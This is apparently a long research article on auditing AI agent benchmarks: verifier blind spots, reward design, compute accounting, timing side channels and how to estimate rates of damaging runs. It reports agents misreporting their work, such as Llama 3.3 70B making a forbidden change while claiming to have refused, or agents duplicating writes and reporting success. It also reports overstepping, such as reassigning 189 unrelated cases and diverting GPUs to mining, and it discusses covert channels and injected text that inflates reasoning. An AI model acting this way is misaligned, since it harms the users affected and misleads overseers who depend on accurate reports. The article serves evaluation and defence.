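WorkArena has a check for unrequested changes. When an agent fills in a form, the verifier compares the requested fields with the saved record. For the other fields, it relies on a script in the web page that sets a flag if any of them changes, and the reward is 0 if the flag is set. But the flag exists only in that page, and submitting the form loads a new page, so the flag is usually gone when the verifier checks for it after submission.

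Abrich planned 84 pairs of runs. In each pair, one run filled in only the requested fields and the other also filled in an extra one. Only 36 pairs produced usable evidence, and in all 36 the verifier, called once after submission, passed both runs. In 27 of the other pairs, WorkArena had generated a new serial number for each copy of the task, so the two runs no longer had the same expected record. In the remaining 21, the extra field was hidden, disabled or read-only. The 36 usable pairs cover 12 fields on two of the four forms, and Abrich had already seen the verifier pass runs with those 12 fields in an earlier experiment.

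Calling the verifier once after submission is realistic for some agents but not for all. BrowserGym, the framework that runs WorkArena, grades after every step, and a step can contain several actions. An agent that fills in the form and submits it in a single step gets one check, after the page has changed. An agent that takes one action per step gets checks along the way, while the flag still exists. Abrich tested this second case on the same 12 fields:

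| Extra field | When the run filled it in | Runs | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any type | First | 12 | 0 |
| Drop-down menu | Last | 4 | 0 |
| Text field or link to another record | Last | 8 | 1 |

The likely explanation is that browsers report a change to a drop-down menu as soon as somebody chooses an option, but report a change to a text field only when the cursor leaves it. If the text field is the last one, the cursor leaves it only when the agent clicks the submit button, and the new page then erases the flag. Readings taken just before submission fit this explanation, since the flag was set in all four drop-down runs and in none of the eight others. But in two runs involving one particular field, the flag survived submission and the verifier rejected the run, which Abrich cannot explain.

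A copy of the verifier that keeps the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs and passed all 12 correct ones. The original verifier caught planted omissions, as AppWorld's did. It rejected 84 of the 93 runs with omissions, and the other nine were harmless because the form's default value happened to be the requested one.

### Results from other verifiers

Some independent evidence supports the pattern. Abrich describes an August 2026 preprint in which Sun altered the saved final states of correct runs in three benchmarks and regraded them. The official verifiers rejected 100 of 110 harmful alterations. The ten they missed all changed unrelated data in the ToolSandbox benchmark.

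However, verifiers don't always catch incomplete work. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026) tested the official verifier of τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with near-misses, which are correct solutions with one step removed or one value slightly changed. On 33 of 146 tasks, the verifier passed at least one near-miss, and it caught only about half of the near-misses on those tasks. On another 23 tasks, an agent that did nothing would get full marks. AppWorld and WorkArena may be unusually good at checking the requested change.

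Zhang and colleagues also reversed the experiment by deleting one check from the verifier at a time. If no test run's verdict changes, the runs are too weak to show whether that check works. People who write planted errors by hand can use this method to find the parts of the verifier that their errors leave untested.

Automation gives many more tests, but their results are harder to interpret. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) changed values inside generated computer-use tasks and counted a change as caught if a verifier reported a failure or the outcome differed from the known good result. In 5,929 of 17,857 tests, the change was not caught. Some of those changes probably made no difference to the result, so the 5,929 should not all be counted as verifier errors. Abrich's inspection step is meant to separate harmless changes from effects the verifier missed, and it has to be designed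 for the effect being tested.

Inspecting for side effects relies on the simulated software working as documented. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, checked 34 tools from four benchmarks against their documentation and confirmed seven defects. One τ²-bench tool is supposed to add mobile data only to active phone lines, but that check is commented out in the code, so using the tool on a suspended line adds 40 gigabytes and an 80-dollar bill. In a medical benchmark, the agent receives a message that its change to a patient's record succeeded, although the environment never saves any changes. The benchmark's paper describes this simplification, but the agent doesn't see that description. Comparing the records before and after would therefore show no changes, however many the agent had tried to make.

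### What the duplicate earns in training

AppWorld's tests also supply training rewards. Three methods published in 2026 each train on 90 AppWorld tasks, the size of the released training set, which includes all three variants of the dinner task. The duplicate passes the same tests as the correct run, so each method's formula gives both runs the same reward:

| Method | Reward for a run | Correct run | Duplicate |
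|---|---|---|---|
| CANOPY, by Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less* | 1 if every test passes, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) | Fraction of tests passed | 1 | 1 |
| Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit* | 1 for success, plus half the gain in the fraction of checks passed | 1.5 | 1.5 |

ProCredit might seem better placed to notice the duplicate, because it also scores each turn separately. It repeats the checks after every turn and gives turn $t$ the return

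$$G_t = R + c\,(\Phi_T - \Phi_{t-1})$$

where $R$ is the reward for success, $\Phi_t$ is the fraction of checks that pass after turn $t$, $T$ is the last turn and $c$ is 0.5. Suppose that all the checks already pass and the agent then spends a turn sending Cho the second request. Both values of $\Phi$ are 1, so $G_t = 1$. A turn that only looked something up at that point would get exactly the same credit.

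Pu and colleagues argue that a reward given only for fully correct runs "has no proxy to drift toward". But the reward measures whether the tests pass, and the duplicate shows that passing isn't always the same as being correct. Their method happens to be more exposed to this problem than some older ones because they deliberately keep the hardest tasks, including the dinner task. Three earlier methods that Abrich examined leave the hardest tasks out of training.

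When the duplicate earns equal reward, $\Delta$ in the earlier notation is zero, so training would neither teach an agent to send the second request nor stop one that already does. But an agent that retries after an unclear error will sometimes rescue a run in which the first write really failed. If the tests never penalize unnecessary retries, retrying has a positive $\Delta$ overall, and training could make duplicates more common as a by-product. This is a prediction from the formulas, as Abrich trained no models. Abrich proposes testing it by training one model on the original tests and another on the repaired ones, then counting duplicate writes.

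Agents sometimes repeat this call on their own. AppWorld released runs from 2024 in which agents attempted the test tasks, and 249 of these runs created a payment request. In 29 of them the agent made the same call twice, and in 6 the database ended up with two identical requests. All 29 runs failed, so none passed undeservedly. In nine cases a failed test required exactly one new request, so some AppWorld templates already have the count check that the dinner task lacks.

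Newer models have the same difficulty when they can't find out whether a write succeeded. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) told frontier models to perform each action exactly once, then interfered with the responses. The agent duplicated the write in 0.5% of episodes when it could look up what had happened, but in 56% when the first request was still on its way and a lookup showed nothing yet. It reported success in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate. Tools that recognize repeated requests prevent most duplicates, but a training environment without such tools needs tests that count how many times each write occurred.

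### Verifiers that compare the whole state

Adding one assertion per template fixes gaps one at a time, after somebody has found them. *Agent-Diff* applies its general rule against unexplained changes to all of its 224 tasks, which use copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Each expected change has an assertion that names the kind of change, the table, the required field values and the expected number of matching entries. The score for a task is

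$$s = \text{clean} \times \sum_{a} \text{sat}(a)$$

where $\text{sat}(a)$ is 1 if assertion $a$ holds. The factor $\text{clean}$ is 0 if the state diff contains an unexplained change, and 1 otherwise. An agent that does everything right and also renames an unrelated file therefore scores zero.

The dinner task shows why the expected number is necessary even here. The second request to Cho has the right receiver and amount, so it fits the description of an expected change. The general rule alone might let it through, and so might an authorization set that ignores repetition. But the request exceeds the expected count of one.

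Agent-Diff would still miss part of the damage because its copies of the services leave out internal effects such as notifications, on the grounds that the agent can't see them and they don't matter for evaluation. Cho may find the second notification the most annoying part. Language models also drafted the assertions, and people reviewed the tasks afterwards, so planted side effects would be a good test of this verifier too.

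EffectMatch, the system in *Beyond Approved Actions*, makes the same kind of comparison before the data is saved. It compares the pending changes with an outcome that somebody approved in advance and blocks the changes if they don't match. As with Agent-Diff, the result depends on how well that person described the outcome.

### Rejecting correct work

Stricter checks may fail good runs, and verifiers already do this fairly often. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. They judged 23 of these verdicts (15.3%) to be wrong. In 16 cases the checker rejected a completed task, and in the other seven the task was broken. WebArena, for example, failed an agent that had correctly listed five book recommendations.

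WorkArena let every unrequested field through in Abrich's main test, but Dong and colleagues found no clear case of it failing a correct run among the 24 WorkArena failures they reviewed. They looked only at failures, and Abrich planted errors only in correct runs, so neither audit shows how accurate WorkArena is overall.

Other audits count the mistakes differently. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Bhat, Vaghasiya and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts who reviewed 496 tool-calling tasks disagreed with the automatic verdict on 92. The causes included overly rigid state comparisons and wrong reference answers. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Repairing the defects raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed their ranking.

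Verifiers written by language models tend to be too strict. Zhang and colleagues had an agent write a verifier from the task description, without access to the reference solution. On Terminal-Bench, the verifiers from their own system accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. On τ²-bench, without guidance to check outcomes and ignore incidental details, the agent wrote more checks, and its verifiers rejected even more correct work.

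A verifier that fails every run would catch every planted side effect, so a test also needs harmless edits that the verifier should pass. Zhang and colleagues add an unnecessary read-only call to a correct run and require the verifier to pass it, which it always did on τ²-bench. If the verifier compares the whole state, the harmless cases should also include a different valid solution, the same writes in another order, and a change to an automatic timestamp.

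## Measuring compute use and timing leaks

A verifier that compares every row of a database can still give the same score to two runs when one used a hundred times as much computing power as the other. The inventory of the date-library run would not show the difference either. Processor time does not appear in a snapshot, so it has to be measured while the agent works.

### Charging resources to one run

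| Resource | Where to read it | What distorts the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Usage fields in the model provider's responses | Cached tokens; a second model that the agent calls as a tool |
| Processor time, peak memory | Operating system counters for the run's processes | Jobs that the agent leaves for later |
| GPU time | Device counters or the model server's log | Requests from many users in one batch |
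| Disk writes | Counters of bytes written | Logs kept by the agent's own software |
| Paid calls and money | Bills, with a label for each run | Discounts, late charges |

On Linux, a control group keeps one set of counters for a program and everything it starts. If each run has its own group, the counters include every program the agent's commands start, including those that have exited. Like the process tree, the group does not include a script that the system's scheduler runs later.

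GPU time on a shared model server is harder to divide. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) explains that mainstream serving engines work in steps, each processing a batch of requests that may come from many customers. One run's share of a step has no exact value, so a developer has to estimate it, for instance from the number of tokens processed. Total use is still informative on machines reserved for training. The GPUs that ROME's agents diverted to mining would have been busy with work that no training job accounted for.

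Money is an imperfect common unit for compute use because prices depend on more than the work done. An agent usually resends the whole conversation with every request. If the conversation starts at 5,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 between requests, the agent sends 290,000 input tokens over 20 requests, of which only 24,000 are new. The provider may keep its earlier calculations for the other 266,000 in a cache and charge less for them. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that OpenAI's discount on cached input for its GPT-5 models was 90%. At that discount, the input costs as much as 50,600 full-price tokens if every repeated token is in the cache, and nearly six times as much if none is. Some providers keep cached text for only about five minutes, so a slow tool call could raise the bill for otherwise identical work. New, cached and output tokens therefore need separate counts.

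### When the surrounding software uses the resources

In June 2026 the GitHub user 1996fanrui reported, in *Codex SQLite feedback logs can write ~640 TB/year*, that OpenAI's coding agent Codex was constantly writing diagnostic logs to a database on the user's machine. Notebookcheck reports that about 37 terabytes were written to the drive in 21 days of uptime, an average of 20 megabytes per second. Classmethod's *Do AI Coding CLI Tools Destroy SSDs?* puts the rated lifetime of one popular one-terabyte drive at about 600 terabytes of writes, a limit this rate would reach in less than a year. Codex kept logging in full detail even when the user had set it to log only warnings, and the database's method of saving changes multiplied the writes. OpenAI merged fixes and closed the issue on 22 June.

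Comparing the disk before and after a run would have missed almost all of these writes. The database stayed about the same size because the program removed old entries as it added new ones. The drive's counter recorded the writes but not which program made them, so the 37 terabytes may include some from other software. Measuring how much each program wrote requires a counter for each process.

Even that doesn't separate Codex from the model, because Codex also starts the commands that the model requests. A developer can run those commands in a separate control group. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex keeps its logs, caches and settings in a single directory, so a developer can also put that directory on a separate disk and count the writes there separately. The division isn't perfect, because an agent's directory may also hold notes that the model chose to write, like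 the one from the date-library run. Leaving Codex open without a task gives a third estimate, of what it writes by itself.

Another report, Jolg42's *Codex Desktop continuously generates Crashpad pending dumps, growing without any limit*, describes 4.9 gigabytes of crash records in 54,504 files after one day. A snapshot would have caught this immediately because the files were still there. The model didn't cause either problem, so training it differently would not have fixed them.

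Some logging is necessary. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says the company keeps records from the agent so it can audit what the agent did. Those records use disk space too, so an evaluator should measure their size on a short run before starting thousands of long ones.

### Penalties for length

Developers who want cheaper runs often put the cost into the training reward. They usually penalize length, because tokens are easy to count. The team behind Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from 2025, sampled several answers to each question and gave answer $i$ a length reward based on

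$$\lambda_i = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the answer's length, and $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. Correct answers of 2,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens would receive 0.5, 0 and −0.5. A wrong answer can lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short. Without that rule, a model might earn something by giving up quickly.

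The short-answer version of Kimi k1.5 solved 60.8% of problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, using 3,272 tokens on average, while the long-answer version solved 77.5%. The length penalty may not explain the whole drop in accuracy, because the team also lowered the maximum length during this phase of training. Another approach is to state a token budget in the prompt and subtract reward when the model misses it, which lets the user choose how much accuracy to trade for fewer tokens.

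A token penalty can increase an agent's total cost by favoring actions that use few tokens but more computation elsewhere. Suppose the agent can find the cause of the 29 February bug either by reading the code, which takes 4,000 tokens, or by running the test suite on every past version of the library, which takes a 60-token command and 40 minutes on 16 processor cores. At invented prices of 10 dollars per million tokens and 5 cents per core-hour, reading the code costs 4 cents and running the tests costs about 53 cents.

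If both routes pass equally often, the reward gap $\Delta$ between them is zero, and training on the tests alone has no preference. A penalty of $w$ per token changes that to

$$\Delta = w\,(4000 - 60) = 3940\,w$$

in favour of the search. The length penalty has made training favour a route that costs 13 times as much. A better version charges for everything the run uses:

$$r = r(y) - \sum_k w_k c_k$$

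Here $c_k$ is the amount of resource $k$ used and $w_k$ is its weight. A resource left out of the sum carries no penalty, so training will shift work towards it if that reduces the use of a resource in the sum. Tokens used by a second model are easy to forget because they may be billed separately.

Text from outside can also make an agent use more compute. In *OverThink* (2025), Kumar and colleagues tested reasoning models on web content altered to make them think longer. Responses slowed by up to 18 times on one set of questions and 46 times on another, while the answers remained appropriate. Grading only the answers would miss this, but comparing the token count with the usual count for the task would reveal it. The tests covered single answers, and an agent that reads many pages in one run has more chances to encounter such text.

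### Information in how long things take

Running a program uses machine time, and the amount it uses can also give away information. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could use someone else's program without letting it pass the customer's data to the program's owner. Even if files and messages were blocked, the program could encode a few bits in the amount it bills. It could also alternate between heavy calculation and disk work, and another program on the same machine could detect the changes in speed. This signal would be noisy and perhaps very slow, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable encoding could make it reliable, however small the effect.

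Lampson called channels like the changes in speed covert, because nobody intended them to carry information. The remedy was to let the customer decide what goes into each channel and have the operating system enforce that decision, for example by slowing the program down to a fixed schedule. Lampson warned that this might take a lot of resources and suggested limiting the number of bits as a less demanding alternative. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that closing covert channels seemed to require an "unreasonable performance penalty", while the other kinds could be closed with little effect on performance. One idea was to show each program a virtual clock that depends only on its own activity, but users could still time the program with clocks outside the computer.

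Lampson's program leaks on purpose. In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that honest programs can leak through timing as well. Many implementations of encryption performed an extra multiplication for each 1 in the secret key, and the time this took varied with the message. An observer who had timings for many messages could guess the key bit by bit and subtract the time that the guessed steps should have taken. If the first $b$ of $w$ bits are right, the variance of what remains is about

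$$\mathrm{Var}(e) + (w - b)\,\mathrm{Var}(t)$$

where $e$ is measurement noise and $t$ is the time of one step. Each correct guess lowers the variance and a wrong one raises it, so the observer can check every bit before going on to the next.

Most known timing leaks in language-model services are of the kind Kocher described, in which the serving system handles some data faster than other data. A model could in principle also send its own signal by varying when it acts or how much work it does.

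### Prompt caches

A model has to process the whole prompt before it can write its first word. A serving engine can save the intermediate results, called the KV cache, and reuse them for a later prompt that begins with the same text. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) found that a small open model produced its first token in 22% of the usual time when the prompt was cached. If customers share the cache, a fast response to a text can therefore reveal that somebody else sent it recently.

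Suppose a service takes 500 milliseconds on average for an uncached prompt and 400 for a cached one, with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds due to network and server load. A customer who calls every response under 450 milliseconds "cached" will be right about 69% of the time. Averaging 25 independent measurements would raise this above 99%. But independent measurements are difficult to get, because sending a text to test for it also puts it in the cache, so the next response may be fast only because of the customer's earlier test.

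Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, avoided this problem by playing both customers:

1. One account sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters, up to 25 times.
2. Another account sends a prompt that shares the first 95% of it, and records the time to the first token.
3. For comparison, the audit also records times for completely new random prompts.
4. With 250 times of each kind, a statistical test looks for a difference between the two distributions. Gu and colleagues counted a result only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million audits.

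The tests first used a single account in both roles, then two accounts in the same organization, and finally two unrelated accounts, which showed how widely each provider shared its cache. The largest tests cost $1.69 to $8.44 each for the chat models.

An audit of 17 providers in September and October 2024 detected caching at eight of them. At seven, it detected caches shared between unrelated customers, including in OpenAI's service for turning text into numerical vectors. A negative result didn't rule out caching. For example, the audit found no difference in timing at DeepSeek, even though DeepSeek's responses reported cached tokens.

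The timings also revealed a detail of the OpenAI model's design that OpenAI had not made public. Calculations for the start of a prompt can be reused with a different ending only if each token's calculation ignores the tokens after it, so the model must have worked this way.

The audit is strong evidence that caches were shared, but it doesn't show that strangers could read each other's prompts. Gu and colleagues tried to recover unknown prompts one token at a time but couldn't in practice. A single wrong token ends the match, and they couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token. After they reported their findings to the providers, at least five made changes.

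Fahey's tests from November and December 2025 suggest that the direct services had by then closed this leak. Fahey found no sharing between separate accounts at OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks. Sharing returned when the same requests went through OpenRouter, which forwards customers' requests to many providers using its own accounts, so all its customers look like one organization to the provider. On Groq, the usage field showed cached tokens in all the tests between two customers, so the sharing was visible without measuring timing. On OpenAI, the field showed cached tokens in 4.8% of requests. The sharing disappeared when customers supplied their own provider keys. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but Fahey heard nothing further after sending an invitation.

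### The cost of hiding a cached prompt

The simplest defence gives each customer a secret value, called a salt, which goes into the label of everything that customer caches, so entries from different customers never match. This closes the leak between accounts, but the system can no longer save computation by reusing cached text that customers have in common.

Researchers disagree about how much that saving is worth. Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to keep much of the benefit, because different people rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) found that isolation increased ordinary users' median wait for the first token by about 45% on a 14-billion-parameter model at moderate load. On smaller models under heavier load, the wait was several times as long. The loss presumably depends on how many customers use the same templates and documents.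 Addagada proposes a compromise: share the common template and apply the salt only where prompts begin to differ. In a simulation, this kept an estimated 93% of the cache's benefit, but other customers could still find out that somebody had used the template.

Yan and Zhang keep the shared cache and delay responses instead. Their system counts how many different continuations people have tried after a sensitive piece of text. Once there are too many, it delays each response so that the timing resembles that of an uncached prompt, while the GPU continues with other requests at full speed. Across the models they tested, the delays reduced the success of three known attacks to nearly the level of guessing.

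Sun and Xiao's results point to a problem with this kind of defence, because delaying the response to a cached prompt doesn't change when the requests waiting behind it finish. When a cached prompt saves time, the engine immediately uses that time for those requests. In one test on an otherwise idle server, a cached text of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests in the queue finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

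Sun and Xiao measured the leak as the chance that an observer says "cached" when a text is cached, minus the chance of saying so when it isn't. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect observer scores 1. When the cached request's own timing was completely hidden, an observer who could see only other requests still scored 0.96 to 0.99. Lowering the score to 0.1 by adding random delays to every response required an average delay of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds, depending on the case.

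They didn't test *Mirage*, but it frees GPU time for other requests, which is the saving they measured. The two papers also have different aims. Yan and Zhang want to stop someone from reconstructing unknown text through many guesses, and they don't claim to hide the first few. Sun and Xiao ask whether one attempt can reveal that a known text is present. A defence might prevent reconstruction and still allow this kind of detection.

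Sun and Xiao also prove a limit on all such defences. Suppose no customer within the rate limits can score above $\varepsilon$ on any text. Then what a customer gains from a text that $k$ other accounts sent is at most

$$R\,k\,\varepsilon$$

where $R$ is the range of whatever the customer cares about. If that is a waiting time between 0 and 2 seconds, ten other accounts sent the text and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the average saving is at most 20 milliseconds. With no leakage at all, customers save nothing and only the provider benefits. This resembles Lipner's conclusion about covert channels, except that here the loss of performance follows from a proof (with some conditions on how customers behave).

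Sun and Xiao therefore recommend a separate salt for every group whose data must stay apart. Providers now generally separate caches by organization, workspace or account, but this is too coarse for a company that serves many clients' agents through one account. The provider can enforce finer boundaries only if the company passes them on. Sun and Xiao took their measurements on laboratory servers, so the results don't establish how much any commercial service leaks today.

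### What an encrypted conversation gives away

Someone who can watch the network can also learn from timing, even without an account with the provider. Chat services often send a response one token at a time. Encryption hides the words but not when each packet arrives or how large it is.

The arrival times depend on the text partly because of a method called speculative decoding. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once and keeps them up to the first disagreement. If the draft has $k$ tokens and the large model accepts each one independently with probability $a$, a single check produces on average

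$$\frac{1-a^{k+1}}{1-a}$$

tokens, counting the one that the large model adds itself. For drafts of four tokens, this is about 4.1 when $a$ is 0.9 and 1.9 when $a$ is 0.5. Predictable text can therefore arrive about twice as fast as difficult text.

Carlini and Nasr showed in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024) that these timing differences can be measured over a network. On open-source systems, they could identify the topic of a conversation, such as medical advice or coding help, from timing alone with more than 90% precision. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could distinguish between specific messages or infer the user's language. They reported the attacks to OpenAI in January 2024 and to Anthropic in April 2024.

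In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft studied 28 models using both packet timing and packet size. They sent each model 100 versions of a question on one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, 100 times each, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to detect the topic from the encrypted traffic, keeping some versions of the question for testing.

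Their main score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that really are about the topic, with recall, the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100% and guessing scores about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. Packet sizes usually gave away more than timing, but not always:

| Model | Best score from sizes alone | Best score from timing alone |
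|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100.0% | 64.3% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o mini | 98.6% | 76.7% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5% | 83.4% |
| Amazon's Nova Lite | 70.5% | 67.7% |

McDonald and Bar Or also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models, they projected 100% precision while finding 5% to 20% of the target conversations. This projection is fragile because it depends on seeing no false alarms in a limited sample. Even if all 11,716 unrelated conversations had been available for testing, a single false alarm would have reduced the projected precision at 5% recall to about 6%. The classifiers clearly recognize the topic, but we can't tell from these data whether they would be accurate enough to search a whole country's traffic.

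The three defences they tested helped only partly against GPT-4o mini, which was unusually resistant to them:

| Defence | Score before and after | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to vary packet sizes | 97.5% to 92.9% | Some extra data |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% to 94.8% | Text arrives in larger pieces |
| Adding fake packets | 98.1% to 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

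For most of the other models they tried, sending at least five tokens at a time removed most of the risk. By November 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had introduced fixes, while other providers had declined or not replied. McDonald and Bar Or thought random padding probably made the attack impractical for now, though better classifiers could change that.

The pattern of an agent's traffic may also reveal roughly when it calls tools and how much text it sends. The date-library inventory had one row for traffic to the model's provider, which listed the code as the content. For a confidential project, the maintainer might also record who can observe the packets.

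### Keeping information out

These leaks all carry information out of a computer. *Side-channels*, a post on an AI safety forum, argues that keeping information from getting in is much easier. Running a program produces heat, sound, magnetic fields and delays, and an outside observer can measure any of them. A program that only computes a fixed mathematical function has no such instruments. If $x$ is everything the program receives, $w$ is the state of the outside world and the hardware works correctly, then

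$$y = f(x)$$

and $w$ doesn't appear. The result is the same on a busy machine as on an idle one, so the program can't use it to find out which it is on. Whatever it learns about the world has to come from $x$.

This argument holds only if the program has no clock, network connection or source of randomness, and the hardware corrects memory errors. The training data must also leave out whatever the program shouldn't learn. A system that learns Go by playing against itself can meet this last condition, but one that learns from internet text can't, because the text describes the world directly.

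Readers of the post doubted that real hardware behaves like a mathematical function. Computers round their results, for example, so the sum of a long list can depend slightly on how the processor divided up the work. A program could learn a little about the machine from those rounding errors. The post's author thought most such details would reveal very little.

Another reader pointed out that cosmic rays sometimes change bits in memory. The author cited rates of 0.2 to 20 faults per billion device-hours and estimated that training GPT-3 took 1 to 3 million device-hours, which implies 0.0002 to 0.06 expected faults for the whole training run. Any that occurred would be nearly random.

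A more serious objection was that the argument is partly circular. Outside information gets in through behaviour that isn't determined by the inputs, so ruling out such behaviour assumes the conclusion. The hard part is ruling it out on real processors, where a program might find an unexpected way to measure time. The author replied that blockchain programs already run deterministically, and expected that AI training could too, with little overhead, if developers took care.

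Ordinary model servers don't yet meet the condition. Sun and Xiao note that a model's answer depends only on its own request if the server uses "batch-invariant" calculations, which version 0.26 of the popular engine vLLM lacks. Without them, other customers' requests in the same batch can slightly change the rounding and occasionally the word the model chooses. This is a tiny inward channel, and it also means repeating a run with the same settings may not give the same trace.

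The date-library agent is much further from the ideal, since it can read the clock, download packages and time its own commands. An evaluator who needs to restrict what an agent can learn could give it a fixed clock and recorded responses, though this would make the test less realistic. The evaluator could then list nearly everything that reaches the agent, but it is harder to list every way information can leave. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every outward channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

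## Estimating how often unwanted effects occur

A developer who tests the date-library agent once learns about only that run, even if they record everything the agent did and judge it all correctly. Suppose the agent leaves the documentation server running in 5% of its attempts to fix the 29 February bug. A single test will most likely not show this, and the developer may conclude that the agent always shuts the server down.

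### How many runs it takes

If an effect occurs with probability $p$ in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For the server, this is 5% with one run and 64% with twenty. Setting the formula equal to 95% and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| Rate of the effect | Runs needed for a 95% chance of one sighting |
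|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 0.019% | About 15,800 |

After $n$ runs without an unwanted effect, a developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about $3/n$. After a hundred such runs, the rate could still be as high as about 3%.

Seeing an effect once shows that it is possible but gives only a rough idea of its rate. Seeing the server once in twenty runs is compatible with any rate from about 0.1% to 25%. With $k$ sightings, the estimate has a relative error of roughly $1/\sqrt{k}$, so estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 25 sightings. At a rate of 0.019%, 25 sightings would take more than 130,000 runs.

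The formula also assumes that every run has the same chance of going wrong. Twenty tasks with an average failure rate of 5% might each go wrong 5% of the time, or nineteen might never go wrong while one goes wrong every time. Running each task once would find a problem 64% of the time in the first case and always in the second.

### Repeated runs of the same task

Khurdi tested which of these descriptions fits real agents, using 2,128 runs of nine models on 20 tasks in the simulated customer-service and IT databases. The main design gave each model 8 runs on fourteen of the tasks and 16 on the other six. Three models had 32 runs on the task where a change request lacks the required approval. Every run started from a fresh database, and a run counted as damaging if the state diff showed an irreversible change outside the task's scope.

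No model caused damage in every run of any task. These are the results for the approval task:

| Model | Damaging runs | Chance that a single run looks clean |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12 of 16 | 25% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12 of 32 | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 4 of 16 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 of 32 | 84% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 of 32 | 88% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1 of 16 | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 16 | 94% |

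Khurdi doesn't rank the models by these figures because they ran on different companies' servers. Small samples also make the figures unstable. In an earlier pilot, Qwen3 32B caused damage in 3 of 8 runs, which would have put it level with gpt-oss-120b.

If Opus 4.6's true rate of damage on this task is 5 in 32, an auditor would need about 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing any. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is 5% to 33%, so the auditor could need as few as 8 runs or as many as 55. Across the 13 pairs of model and task that caused damage during development, a single run would have missed the problem 80% of the time on average. For three models that Khurdi first ran after finalizing the predictions, the figure was 57.5%, but it was based on five pairs, fewer than the eight Khurdi had required to treat it as confirmation.

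Less capable models caused damage on more tasks. The smallest model did so on 7 of the 20 tasks, and each of the four most capable did so on one. The models also differ in family and training, so capability may not be the reason. Opus 4.6 now has several successors, and newer models may do better on the one task where it failed.

None of the pairs Khurdi tested fails every time, since each had at least one clean run. This is much weaker evidence about pairs in general, because finding no such case among five damaging pairs is compatible with up to 45% of damaging pairs failing every time. Khurdi also designed the tasks so that damage would be fairly frequent but not certain, so the rates can't be applied to ordinary work.

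The method used to detect damage can change the estimate more than the number of runs does. On the approval task, the benchmark's verifier passed 18 of the three later models' 20 damaging runs, so a rate based on its failures would have been a tenth of the true rate. Across the released results, the verifier passed all 21 damaging runs that left the request's status unchanged and failed all 37 that changed it.

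In 12 of its 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change and also declared that it had refused. A grader reading only the transcript would have counted those 12 runs as safe refusals. Khurdi had hoped to show that agents in general disguise damage in this way, and had written down in advance what would count against the claim. The claim failed because neither of the two models chosen to test it behaved like Llama. gpt-oss-120b declared a refusal in none of its 12 damaging runs, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in one of its four. Khurdi now treats the behaviour as specific to the Llama family.

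A rate of damaging runs also doesn't measure how much damage each run did. In one run, Mistral Small reassigned 189 customer cases that it had no reason to change. That run counts once, as would a run that deleted a user's home directory.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Repeated tests give a rate for the tasks that somebody chose to test. To estimate a rate for ordinary use, a developer needs tasks in the proportions in which people actually bring them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI approaches this:

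1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with a model already in use.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the unreleased model write the next response.
4. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, and have a grading model count the known kinds.
5. After the release, repeat the count on real conversations and compare it with the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and deceiving users about tools. When a rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

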